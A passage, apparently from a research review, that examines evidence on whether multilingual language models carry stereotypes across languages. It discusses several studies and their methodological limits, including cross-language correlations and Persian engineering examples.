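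Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2023) tested for such transfer more directly in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*. They collected people's views of social groups in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi, and measured the associations of mBERT, mT5 and GPT-3.5 in the same languages. They checked whether a model's associations in one language followed the views of people who speak another, and found such leakage in all four languages. Hindi was the most open to influence from the others, and Chinese the least.

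This method can detect leakage only where speakers of different languages disagree. If Dutch and American people hold the same view of nurses, a model's association in Dutch will match both, and the comparison can't show where the association came from. This is a bigger problem for gender than for nationality, because the two countries share so many gender stereotypes.

According to Kalhor and Bahrak, women make up about 70% of engineering and science graduates in Iran, yet the models suggested almost only male names for Persian engineers. Kalhor and Bahrak take this as a sign of Western stereotypes. It could be, but Persian writers may also describe engineers as men, whatever the graduation figures are. Counting how often women's names and words for women appear near "engineer" in Persian text would help decide between these explanations.

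The personality audit offers mixed evidence on whether models reuse their English associations in other languages. If a model simply did so, the statements that separate women from men most in English should also do so in other languages. Claude's ranking of the 16 emotionality statements in Japanese was close to its English ranking (a correlation of 0.83), but the correlation between Korean and English was only 0.26. With so few statements, the true value for Korean could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Choi and colleagues list English training text, English-only safety training and the use of English associations in other languages as possible explanations for their results, but cannot rule out any of them.

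*StereoTales* (2026) reports that harmful associations adapt to the language of the prompt, which would not happen if models only translated English stereotypes. Levy and colleagues' mBERT classifier also rated the same nationalities differently in Italian and English. These findings are compatible with leakage, because a model can share much of what it learns across languages and still use the prompt's language to predict what a writer would say next. A Dutch prompt could then produce Dutch stereotypes where the training data included enough Dutch text, and English ones for jobs or groups that Dutch writers rarely mention.
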